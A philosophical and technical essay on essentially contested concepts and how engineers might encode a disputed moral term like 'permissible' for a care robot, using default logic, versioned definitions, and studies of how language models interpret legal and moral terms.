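Jeremy Waldron thinks many people misread the word "essentially" in Gallie's phrase "essentially contested concept". In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, he found that American law journals had applied the phrase to more than forty concepts, including bankruptcy, motherhood and prostitution, often meaning only that people argued about them fiercely. On his reading, "essentially" means that the disagreement is at the core of the concept and not just at its edges.

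Two people may agree that the United States is a democracy but be unsure about Malaysia, which is an ordinary borderline case. Other disagreements are about a case that one side regards as the clearest of all. Some people think that if the United States isn't a democracy then nothing is, while others think it is a poor example because it does too little to empower its poorest citizens.

Waldron's main example is the rule of law, which nearly everybody invoked during the dispute over Florida's votes in the 2000 presidential election. One newspaper commentator wrote that the rule of law meant "seeking any court in a storm". James Baker, who spoke for the Bush campaign, said that at some point the rule of law must prevail "and the lawyers must go home". The two men disagreed about whether going to court was a model of the rule of law or had become a threat to it. Waldron accepts that much of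 this was self-serving rhetoric, but he traces the same disagreements back through centuries of legal thought, among writers with no stake in the election.

The patient's refusal of her medicine is a core case in this sense. One nurse may regard respecting a clear and informed refusal as the best example of right care, while the other may think the robot failed a sick woman by letting her go without her medicine. A more precise threshold or a ruling on unusual cases won't help them, because neither nurse is unsure where a line falls and the case is an ordinary one.

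People who disagree about the core meaning of a concept can still agree on some facts about it. Waldron points out that however much people dispute what democracy is, it is false by definition that democracy is a living animal. Similarly, both nurses can accept that every right action has an agent.

### Telling children to be fair

Two people who disagree this deeply may still share a concept. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin illustrated this by imagining that he had told his children not to treat other people unfairly. He would have had some examples in mind, but he would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had never thought of. He would also be ready to admit that an act he had considered fair was unfair if one of his children convinced him.

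Dworkin said that admitting this would not change the instruction, because he had told the children to follow the concept of fairness and not his own conception of it. People share the concept when they agree on many standard cases of unfairness and test harder cases against them. A conception is one person's account of what makes those cases unfair. Ehrenberg's *Law Is Not (Best Considered) an Essentially Contested Concept* illustrates the distinction with justice. People share the idea that justice involves giving everyone what they are due, but on one conception this means redistributing property and on another it means protecting it.

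Dworkin could have given a different kind of instruction, by telling the children to settle every hard case with Bentham's utilitarianism. Using the welfare function from the utilitarian definition of right action, he might have written:

Unfair(a) ↔ ∃b (Alternative(b, a) ∧ W(b) > W(a))

An act is now unfair if and only if some alternative would produce more welfare. Suppose the son enjoys cake far more than the daughter does, so giving him all of it would produce the most welfare. The daughter protests that this is unfair. Under the original instruction, she is arguing about what her father asked for, and she may persuade him. Under the new one, her protest contradicts the definition. She can ask her father to change the instruction, but she can't argue that it already entitled her to some of the cake.

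The same thing happens when a hospital adopts one full definition of fairness for its programs, such as that a policy is fair exactly when no alternative would produce more welfare. If a nurse records that such a policy is unfair, the reasoner will report a contradiction, just as it would if she had classified a person as a building. But she understands the word "unfair". The hospital has kept the word but replaced the concept she shares with her colleagues with one conception of it.

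This choice can be reasonable. The children in Dworkin's example might be too young to work out what fairness requires, and a robot may need a rule that it can apply. Mathematicians also replaced a loose notion of polyhedron with exact ones, and few people regret it. But mathematicians who disagreed about whether a picture frame is a polyhedron could develop both definitions and compare the results. A family with one cake has to choose a single way to divide it, so whoever writes the definition of fairness decides how much each person gets.

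### One dispute or several?

Gallie considered the objection that the rival supporters in his example are just confused. Perhaps one team tries to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and "the champions" means the fastest bowlers to one group of supporters and the straightest to the other. If so, using two separate terms would end the argument, as "has legal child" and "has genetic child" did for the school and the clinic.

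He replied that the teams are playing the same game if each developed its style by imitating a common exemplar, such as an admired early team. Every team accepts that the early team showed how to play, but that team combined speed, direction and spin, so its followers could reasonably disagree about which of these made it great. They are all trying to continue the same achievement, and their dispute over who does so best is genuine.

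However, a shared exemplar isn't enough to show that a dispute is about one thing. Rugby and association football both developed from older football games, and their players could admire the same ancestors. Yet nobody thinks the rugby champions and the football champions have rival claims to one title, because the games have become different activities and people can enjoy both. Gallie needs the parties to a dispute to be pursuing the same thing now, wherever their ideas came from.

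Waldron's revision of the exemplar condition deals with this better. He suggests that rival uses of a contested term may share a concept because they address the same problem. There may be no original example of the rule of law, only the old question of how laws can rule instead of the people who make and interpret them, and rival conceptions are attempts to answer it. This also helps with right action, which has no exemplar. The nurses share the problem of what the robot should do about the pill, so giving their two standards separate names would not end their dispute. A common problem is harder to find for rights. A will theorist who wants to know who controls a duty and an interest theorist who wants to know whom it protects may sometimes be asking different questions, in which case using two words might be enough to end the dispute.

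### Can one side be right?

Another objection is that long disagreement may only show that somebody is wrong. People defended slavery as just for centuries, and the length of that dispute didn't show that both sides were using "just" properly. Gallie claims that some disputes are endless by nature, but we can only observe that a dispute hasn't ended yet.

The philosopher John Gray also doubted whether it makes sense to speak of a contest that nobody can win, which raises the question of why the nurses should argue if neither can prevail. Gallie answered that an argument can have force without convincing everyone. For example, a supporter might be wavering between two teams. He sees from a brilliant performance by the faster team how well speed can develop the exemplar's style, and he changes sides. Firmer supporters of his old team don't switch, but they can see that the performance counts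 in the faster team's favor. His change of mind is rational, although no general principle proves that he now supports the best team. Waldron adds that people can hope to improve a debate without expecting to end it.

This is a good answer to Gray, but it doesn't show that no conception is correct. Ehrenberg cites Christine Swanton's distinction between two versions of the claim that a concept is essentially contested. On the relativist version, no conception is best. On the sceptical version, one may be, but people never have sufficient grounds for believing that it is. The distinction makes a large difference to whether "right" has a correct full definition, because the relativist version rules one out, while the sceptical version allows that one of the nurses may already have written it down. Ehrenberg himself thinks the distinction makes little difference, because he regards the label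 "essentially contested" only as a tool for understanding debates. Dworkin called law an essentially contested concept and still believed that it had a best interpretation.

None of Gallie's conditions supports the relativist version over the sceptical one. People can reasonably rank the parts of an achievement differently even if one ranking is right.

### When the label helps

Ehrenberg doubts that calling a concept "essentially contested" explains much. He observes that writers who use the label often drop one or more of Gallie's conditions, which would be odd if the conditions tested for a property that only some concepts have. He recommends treating essential contestation as a framework to use only when it helps people understand a debate.

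Before calling a concept contested, he would check whether people are treating several concepts as one. "Law" can mean a particular law, a country's legal system or law in general. Nobody seriously disputes that driving above the speed limit is illegal in New York, so at least the concept of a particular law isn't endlessly contested. When people argue about law in general, he thinks, they are mostly offering rival explanations of a practice, and calling the concept contested doesn't clarify their argument. He accepts that the label may suit the rule of law better.

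His advice works well for rights. Hohfeld's four positions already separate the concepts, and once Ann and Ben know their dispute is about her claim to £100, they can settle it by finding out whether he borrowed the money. The general question of which positions deserve the name "right" remains contested. "Right action" also becomes clearer when people separate permissible, required and praiseworthy acts. But the nurses can accept these distinctions and still disagree about whether the robot's act was permissible.

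The label "essentially contested" is of some use here. Engineers who think that "permissible" is merely vague will look for a threshold, and those who think that the nurses lack information will collect more of it. Neither a threshold nor more information will produce agreement. Waldron warns, however, that theorists can use the label as a "cop-out" to avoid answering criticism. Suppose a critic points out that the hospital's rule against deception permits any cruel act that is honest. An engineer who replies that right action is an essentially contested concept may be correct, but the rule still permits the cruel act.

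## Ways to encode a disputed concept

Engineers who accept that two nurses may never agree about right action still have to encode the concept in the ontology. In the earlier example, a patient refuses her medicine, and the care robot could hide it in her soup. Rosa, a nurse, thinks hiding it is permissible because it will improve the patient's health, while Tom, another nurse, thinks it is impermissible because it deceives her. They agree on all the other facts. The engineers have at least five ways to encode "permissible", and a reasoner will draw different conclusions from each.

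### A primitive class with agreed axioms

The most cautious choice is to leave Permissible as a primitive class and add only axioms that both nurses accept. The IEEE working group had a similar aim for its ontology of norms, which Houghtaling and colleagues describe as a minimal set of commitments. The hospital's engineers might write:

∀a (Permissible(a) → ∃x hasAgent(a, x))

∀a (Deceives(a) → CountsAgainst(deception, a))

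∀a (ImprovesHealth(a) → CountsFor(health, a))

Under these axioms, every permissible act has an agent, deceiving somebody always counts against an act, and improving somebody's health always counts in its favour. Given the facts of the case, a reasoner will derive one consideration against hiding the medicine in the soup and one in favour. It can't derive whether the act is permissible, because no axiom connects these considerations to the class Permissible.

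The engineers could let the reasoner infer more by adding an axiom that at least one of the robot's options is always permissible. If Tom then records that hiding the medicine is impermissible, and the only alternative is respecting the refusal, the reasoner will derive that respecting it is required. But people who believe in tragic dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, would reject that axiom, and Dancy would probably reject the one about deception. The axioms that everybody accepts may be few and fairly uninteresting.

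This ontology classifies so little that an unforeseen case is unlikely to show it is wrong, but somebody has to enter a verdict for each act. If Rosa and Tom disagree and both enter their verdicts as facts, the records contradict each other.

### A class for each theory

The engineers can avoid that contradiction by giving each nurse's standard its own class:

PermissibleByWelfare(a) ↔ ∀b (Alternative(b, a) → W(a) ≥ W(b))

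PermissibleByHonesty(a) ↔ ¬Deceives(a)

If total welfare will be 8 with the medicine in the soup and 6 without it, hiding the medicine belongs to the first class but not the second. The same records can contain both conclusions. The hospital could also search for every act the two standards classify differently, which would show its ethics committee where the choice of standard matters.

But the reasoner can no longer infer that anybody disagrees. An act can belong to one class and not the other without anyone being mistaken, just as a box can be red and not heavy. Rosa and Tom each think the other is wrong about the soup, but the ontology has terms for their two conceptions and none for the concept they share. The design also favours theories that fit a formula. A follower of Ross, who thinks that no formula gives the balance of reasons, can't write a definition that a reasoner could apply.

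The engineers might bring back a shared term for the easy cases:

∀a (PermissibleByWelfare(a) ∧ PermissibleByHonesty(a) → Permissible(a))

This axiom makes an act permissible if it passes both tests. Ross would reject it because an honest act that produces the most welfare may still break a promise.

### Verdicts as claims

Engineers who treat each consent as an individual can do the same with verdicts. Rosa's verdict becomes an individual, v, with three links:

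givenBy(v, Rosa)

concerns(v, hide)

hasContent(v, permissible)

Tom's verdict, w, concerns the same act but has the content "impermissible". These statements are all true together, because Rosa did give one verdict and Tom did give the other. A further definition lets the reasoner find their disagreement:

Conflict(v, w) ↔ ∃a (concerns(v, a) ∧ concerns(w, a) ∧ hasContent(v, permissible) ∧ hasContent(w, impermissible))

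In words, verdict v conflicts with verdict w if v is that an act is permissible and w is that the same act is impermissible. Each verdict can also have a date and a reason. The records can include verdicts that everybody now regards as mistaken, and should include them if inspectors are to learn from them.

The reasoner can't infer "it is permissible" from "Rosa judged it permissible". The engineers could give the ethics committee authority over the robot by writing that the robot may do whatever the committee has approved. This would be better than adding an axiom that whatever the committee calls permissible is permissible, which would make the committee infallible about ethics by definition.

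Recording claims also limits what a program can infer about the people who made them. Suppose Tom has recorded that all deception of patients is impermissible, but has recorded nothing about hiding a patient's medicine in soup. His colleagues would assume that he opposes it. The reasoner won't infer this, because it treats the content of his claim as a label and not as a premise. The engineers could add a rule that attributes to each person everything that follows from their claims. But if Tom has contradicted himself even once, the rule will attribute every possible verdict to him, because anything follows from a contradiction.

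### A rule with an exception

Tom may admit that his objection has an exception. If the patient agreed, while she was well, that staff could later hide her medicine, he no longer objects to the deception. Default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter devised, can express this without staff having to record, for every other patient, that she had not agreed. It adds rules to first-order logic that a program applies unless its other information prevents it. Tom's rule could be:

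Deceives(a) : ¬AgreedTo(a) ∧ ¬Permissible(a) / ¬Permissible(a)

The program must be able to derive the part before the colon. The part between the colon and the slash only has to be consistent with the program's other conclusions. If both conditions hold, the program concludes the part after the slash. So if an act deceives a patient, and nothing rules out that she didn't agree to it and that it is impermissible, the program concludes that it is impermissible. In the patient's case, this happens as follows:

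1. Deceives(hide). Staff have recorded this.
2. The records don't show whether the patient agreed, so it is consistent to suppose that she didn't.
3. ¬Permissible(hide). The program applies the rule.
4. AgreedTo(hide). Staff find a letter that she signed two years ago and record her agreement.
5. The supposition in line 2 now contradicts line 4, so the rule no longer applies and the program withdraws line 3.

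Default reasoning is not monotonic, which means that adding a record can remove a conclusion. Unlike a classical conclusion, a default conclusion depends partly on the absence of certain information, so it may no longer follow once that information is added.

The program has withdrawn "impermissible" without concluding "permissible". That seems right, because the letter answers Tom's objection but doesn't show that the medicine is safe. Philosophers call it undercutting when a consideration removes the force of a reason without supporting the other side. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) discusses undercutting and uses default logic to explain how reasons support conclusions.

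Horty also applies his account to Dancy's argument that holism about reasons leads to an extreme particularism. Tom's rule, like the rule about humour, lets a reason vary with the context in a regular way. In a review of Horty's later book, *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) says that Horty favours a more moderate view than Dancy's.

The letter may be only the first exception. The patient may have signed it under pressure from her family, or told a cleaner last week that she had changed her mind. Engineers can write rules for these cases too, but the program will treat the letter as valid until they do.

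Default rules also make it harder for systems to share conclusions. In classical logic, a robot with the hospital's axioms but fewer facts may miss some of the conclusions the hospital's program reaches, but it won't derive their opposites. With default rules, the two systems can apply the same rules correctly and still reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both have an axiom that a treatment is permissible if the patient has agreed to it and her doctor has approved it, but only the hospital has the letter. The hospital's program may conclude that hiding the medicine is permissible, while the robot concludes that it is not.

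A program must also check consistency before it applies a default rule, so engineers who want a guaranteed answer again have to use a language more restricted than first-order logic.

### Ranking the rules

Rosa can write a default rule too:

ImprovesHealth(a) : Permissible(a) / Permissible(a)

The program concludes that an act is permissible if it improves a patient's health and nothing rules out its being permissible. If there is no letter, the program can apply either Tom's rule or Rosa's, and applying one blocks the other. Logicians call this pattern the Nixon Diamond, after Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, but Republicans normally are not.

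In such a case, default logic gives two sets of conclusions, called extensions. Hiding the medicine is permissible in one and impermissible in the other. Each extension is consistent, so the program can't derive every statement from the conflict, as it could from a contradiction in classical logic. Thomason distinguishes a credulous reasoner, who chooses one extension, perhaps arbitrarily, from a sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what all the extensions share and so reaches no verdict on whether hiding the medicine is permissible.

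Horty lets engineers rank the rules. If Tom's rule has priority over Rosa's, the only extension left is the one in which hiding the medicine is impermissible. For Horty, a person's reasons are the premises of the default rules that the person has used, so the program can also report the reason for its verdict, which is that hiding the medicine would deceive the patient. The ranking can also come from default rules. The hospital might write that honesty normally has priority over health, but health has priority if the patient's life is in danger.

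This design is the most informative one for people who think as Ross did. Rosa and Tom can accept both rules and disagree only about which takes priority, and the ontology will show that disagreement. Horty's logic doesn't supply the ranking, however. Horty offers two accounts of what an agent ought to do if the nurses don't supply one either. On the first, an agent ought to do whatever at least one extension supports, so if one rule requires the robot to hide the medicine and another forbids it, the robot ought to hide it and also ought not to hide it. On the second, an agent ought to do only what every extension supports, so the robot has neither obligation. Thomason reports that Horty considers both accounts viable.

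Thomason points out that a sceptic about some rules may have to accept conclusions that a less sceptical person would reject. Suppose the patient's daughter says that her mother once agreed to hidden medicine, and the program has a default rule that what relatives say is true. The program concludes that the patient agreed, so Tom's rule doesn't apply. A hospital that distrusts hearsay might delete this default rule, expecting the program to draw fewer conclusions. But then nothing implies that the patient agreed, so Tom's rule applies again, and if it has priority over Rosa's, the program concludes that hiding the medicine is impermissible.

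### A definition with a version number

The hospital's ethics committee might prefer to settle the matter for the time being. Its first version could be

WardPermits1(a) ↔ ¬Deceives(a)

and after the case of the letter it could adopt a second:

WardPermits2(a) ↔ ¬Deceives(a) ∨ AgreedTo(a)

Under version 2, the ward permits an act if it deceives nobody or if the patient agreed to it. If the letter is on file, a reasoner will derive that the ward permits hiding the medicine. If staff record that the patient never agreed, it will derive that the ward does not permit this. If they record neither agreement nor its absence, an open-world reasoner will leave the question open. The annotations record who adopted each version, when it came into force and how to ask for a change.

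Because the versions are separate classes, the committee can revise its policy without withdrawing any earlier conclusion. Version 1, in force on Monday, did not permit hiding medicine even with a letter, while version 2, in force on Friday, permitted it with one. Both conclusions stay in the records, and an inspector can judge each act by the version in force that day.

The reasoner can't infer that any permitted act is right. The name WardPermits makes this fairly clear, whereas RightAction would not. Tom can also say that version 2 is wrong without contradicting any axiom, and his complaint can go to the committee as a request for version 3.

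Social scientists have measured contested concepts such as democracy and ideology this way for more than fifty years, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI. The paper distinguishes a background concept, the various things people mean by a term, from a systematized concept, the explicit definition researchers adopt. Researchers then use instruments to apply the definition and produce measurements. On the ward, the background concept might be respect for patients, and version 2 might be part of the systematized concept. A program that searches care records for hidden medicine would be an instrument, and three cases in March would be a measurement.

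Keeping the definition separate from the search helps people find out what has gone wrong. If the program finds no cases in April but patients still say that staff trick them, the search may have missed some cases, and the engineers should repair it. Or staff may be tricking patients in ways that the definition leaves out, and the committee needs a new version.

Giving a definition a version number doesn't guarantee that anybody will revise it. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) warns that once routines depend on one meaning of a term, the question becomes hard to reopen. It describes how some judges guard against this by deciding only the dispute in front of them, without making theoretical pronouncements. The committee could likewise define when one ward permits hidden medicine without defining "right action".

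### The robot still has to act

When the soup is ready at noon, the robot has to either add the medicine or leave it out. Whichever design the engineers chose, somebody has to decide which verdict the robot will follow.

| Design | Verdict on hiding the medicine | Who determines what the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive class | None until somebody enters one | Whoever enters it |
| Class for each theory | Permissible by welfare but not by honesty | Whoever chooses the class that the planning software uses |
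| Attributed claims | Permissible according to Rosa, impermissible according to Tom | Whoever decides whose claims count |
| Default rules | Depends on the ranking | Whoever ranks the rules |
| Versioned definition | Permitted if the patient agreed | The committee that adopted the definition |

The engineers have only moved the dispute from the definition of "permissible" to a ranking or a line of planning software. Thomason raises a related problem for Horty's theory. A planner may produce several coherent plans, much as default rules produce several extensions, and an agent can't simply carry out what the plans have in common. Rosa's plan is to put the medicine in the soup and serve it. Tom's is to serve the soup without the medicine and phone the doctor. A robot that carried out only the shared step, serving the soup, would leave the patient without her medicine and the doctor uninformed,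 which neither nurse wants. Thomason concludes that neither the sceptical nor the credulous approach seems appropriate for choosing a plan.

Engineers may not find a neutral way to choose between moral theories. If they give each theory a vote, the result depends on how they count theories, so two versions of utilitarianism could outvote one rule about honesty. If they have the robot do nothing until people agree, the patient doesn't get her medicine. Handing the decision to a person is often sensible, but they still have to specify which person and what the robot should do if nobody answers.

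The best reply is that the choice is now visible, somebody is responsible for it, and people can change it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues observe that institutions fix the meanings of disputed terms all the time, but usually through recognisable procedures with identifiable authors and traceable reasoning, so that others can appeal. If the committee has ranked honesty above health, the patient's son can find out who decided this and ask them to reverse it. He could not do that if the ranking came from the order in which a programmer happened to list the rules.

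The reply gives reasons to prefer some ways of choosing over others, but it doesn't show that the committee chose correctly. It also assumes that the son can find someone to explain the formula and that the committee will listen. Revising the definition won't help the patient who has already eaten the soup.

Making a choice visible can also cause trouble. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that groups sometimes cooperate because a shared term is open to interpretation. Diplomats, for example, draft open clauses so that states with different interests can sign the same agreement. Rosa and Tom may have worked together for years under a policy of "respecting patients" that neither of them had to define. One of them would learn from a written ranking that the hospital had rejected their view. But under the open policy, a patient's treatment may have depended on which nurse was on duty, and the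 patients may never have known.

### Learning a term from use

Language models can apply a term without anybody defining it, because they learn from large amounts of text how people have used words such as "deceive" or "vehicle". They will also give an answer about a case that nobody foresaw. Some judges have tried to use this ability. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, an American insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning.

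*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models handle such questions. It used 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts, for which more than 1,300 people had already judged whether the policy covered a loss. In one, a policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water, and a sculptor's bath cracks and leaks paint. The researchers gave each scenario to 15 models in nine phrasings, for example asking whether the person "is covered" or "is not covered".

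Of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, only nine produced the same judgement under every phrasing. Three models gave the same answer to the basic question in all 138 scenarios. GPT-4 did best. Its judgements accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought each loss was covered. After the researchers used the human answers to choose a cut-off, GPT-4's judgements predicted the majority's view in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". In the case of the paint, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people did.

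The test was demanding, which partly explains these results. One version of the question was whether the model disagreed that somebody was not covered, which people find confusing too, and the human participants didn't answer all nine versions. GPT-4 gave the same judgement under at least eight phrasings in 68 of the 138 scenarios, so its answers were far from random. The models are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the researchers chose the others partly because they had little training beyond the basic stages. The experiment shows that learning from a great deal of text isn't enough to make a model apply a word consistently, but it doesn't show how well current models do.

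Moral terms raise a similar problem in the training of AI models. In Constitutional AI, a training method, a model criticises its own answers against written principles, such as one against harmful answers. For *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers asked five models to judge whether responses complied with 56 such rules, and the models disagreed about many of them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report disagreement in 85% of scenarios about what counts as "humanity's benefit".

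A scenario counted as a disagreement if even one model dissented. If five models each independently gave the usual answer 90% of the time, they would still disagree in about 41% of scenarios, far below the observed 85%. Instructions on how to interpret the rules reduced the disagreement, much as annotations help people understand the terms of an ontology.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubt that reducing disagreement is the right goal. If reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, five models that all gave the same answer would hide that disagreement. They cite experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which models asked to be "unbiased" consistently ignored differences between groups, even though some plausible conceptions of fairness require attention to them. A hospital assistant that worked this way might offer every patient the same gelatine capsules, including patients whose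 religion forbids them. The conception of fairness it applied would not be written down, so nobody could identify which part to change.

A reasoner with an explicit definition has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Once staff have recorded that hiding the medicine deceives the patient, the verdict under WardPermits2 doesn't depend on how anyone phrases the question, and an inspector can check each step. But the definition doesn't determine whether silently stirring a drug into soup is deception. A language model could make that judgement from a nurse's notes and pass it to the reasoner. The derivation would still be reliable, but rewording the notes could change the model's answer and therefore the verdict.

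Examples may help with this step. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles can't settle how they should be interpreted, and proposes supplementing them with human decisions about cases from many contexts and cultures. The hospital could give a model thirty decided cases of hidden medicine and ask which of them a new case most resembles. Somebody would still have to decide the thirty cases, and a new case may resemble both some that the committee allowed and some that it forbade.

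Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a use for a model's sensitivity to wording. In a system for moderating online content, a model judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the policy's writers, because the wording may need revision. A hospital could use the same method to find cases for its committee. The method would catch some borderline cases, but it would miss any case where the model gives the same answer under every paraphrase because it consistently applies one side's conception. The soup might never reach the committee for this reason, even though Rosa and Tom disagree about it.
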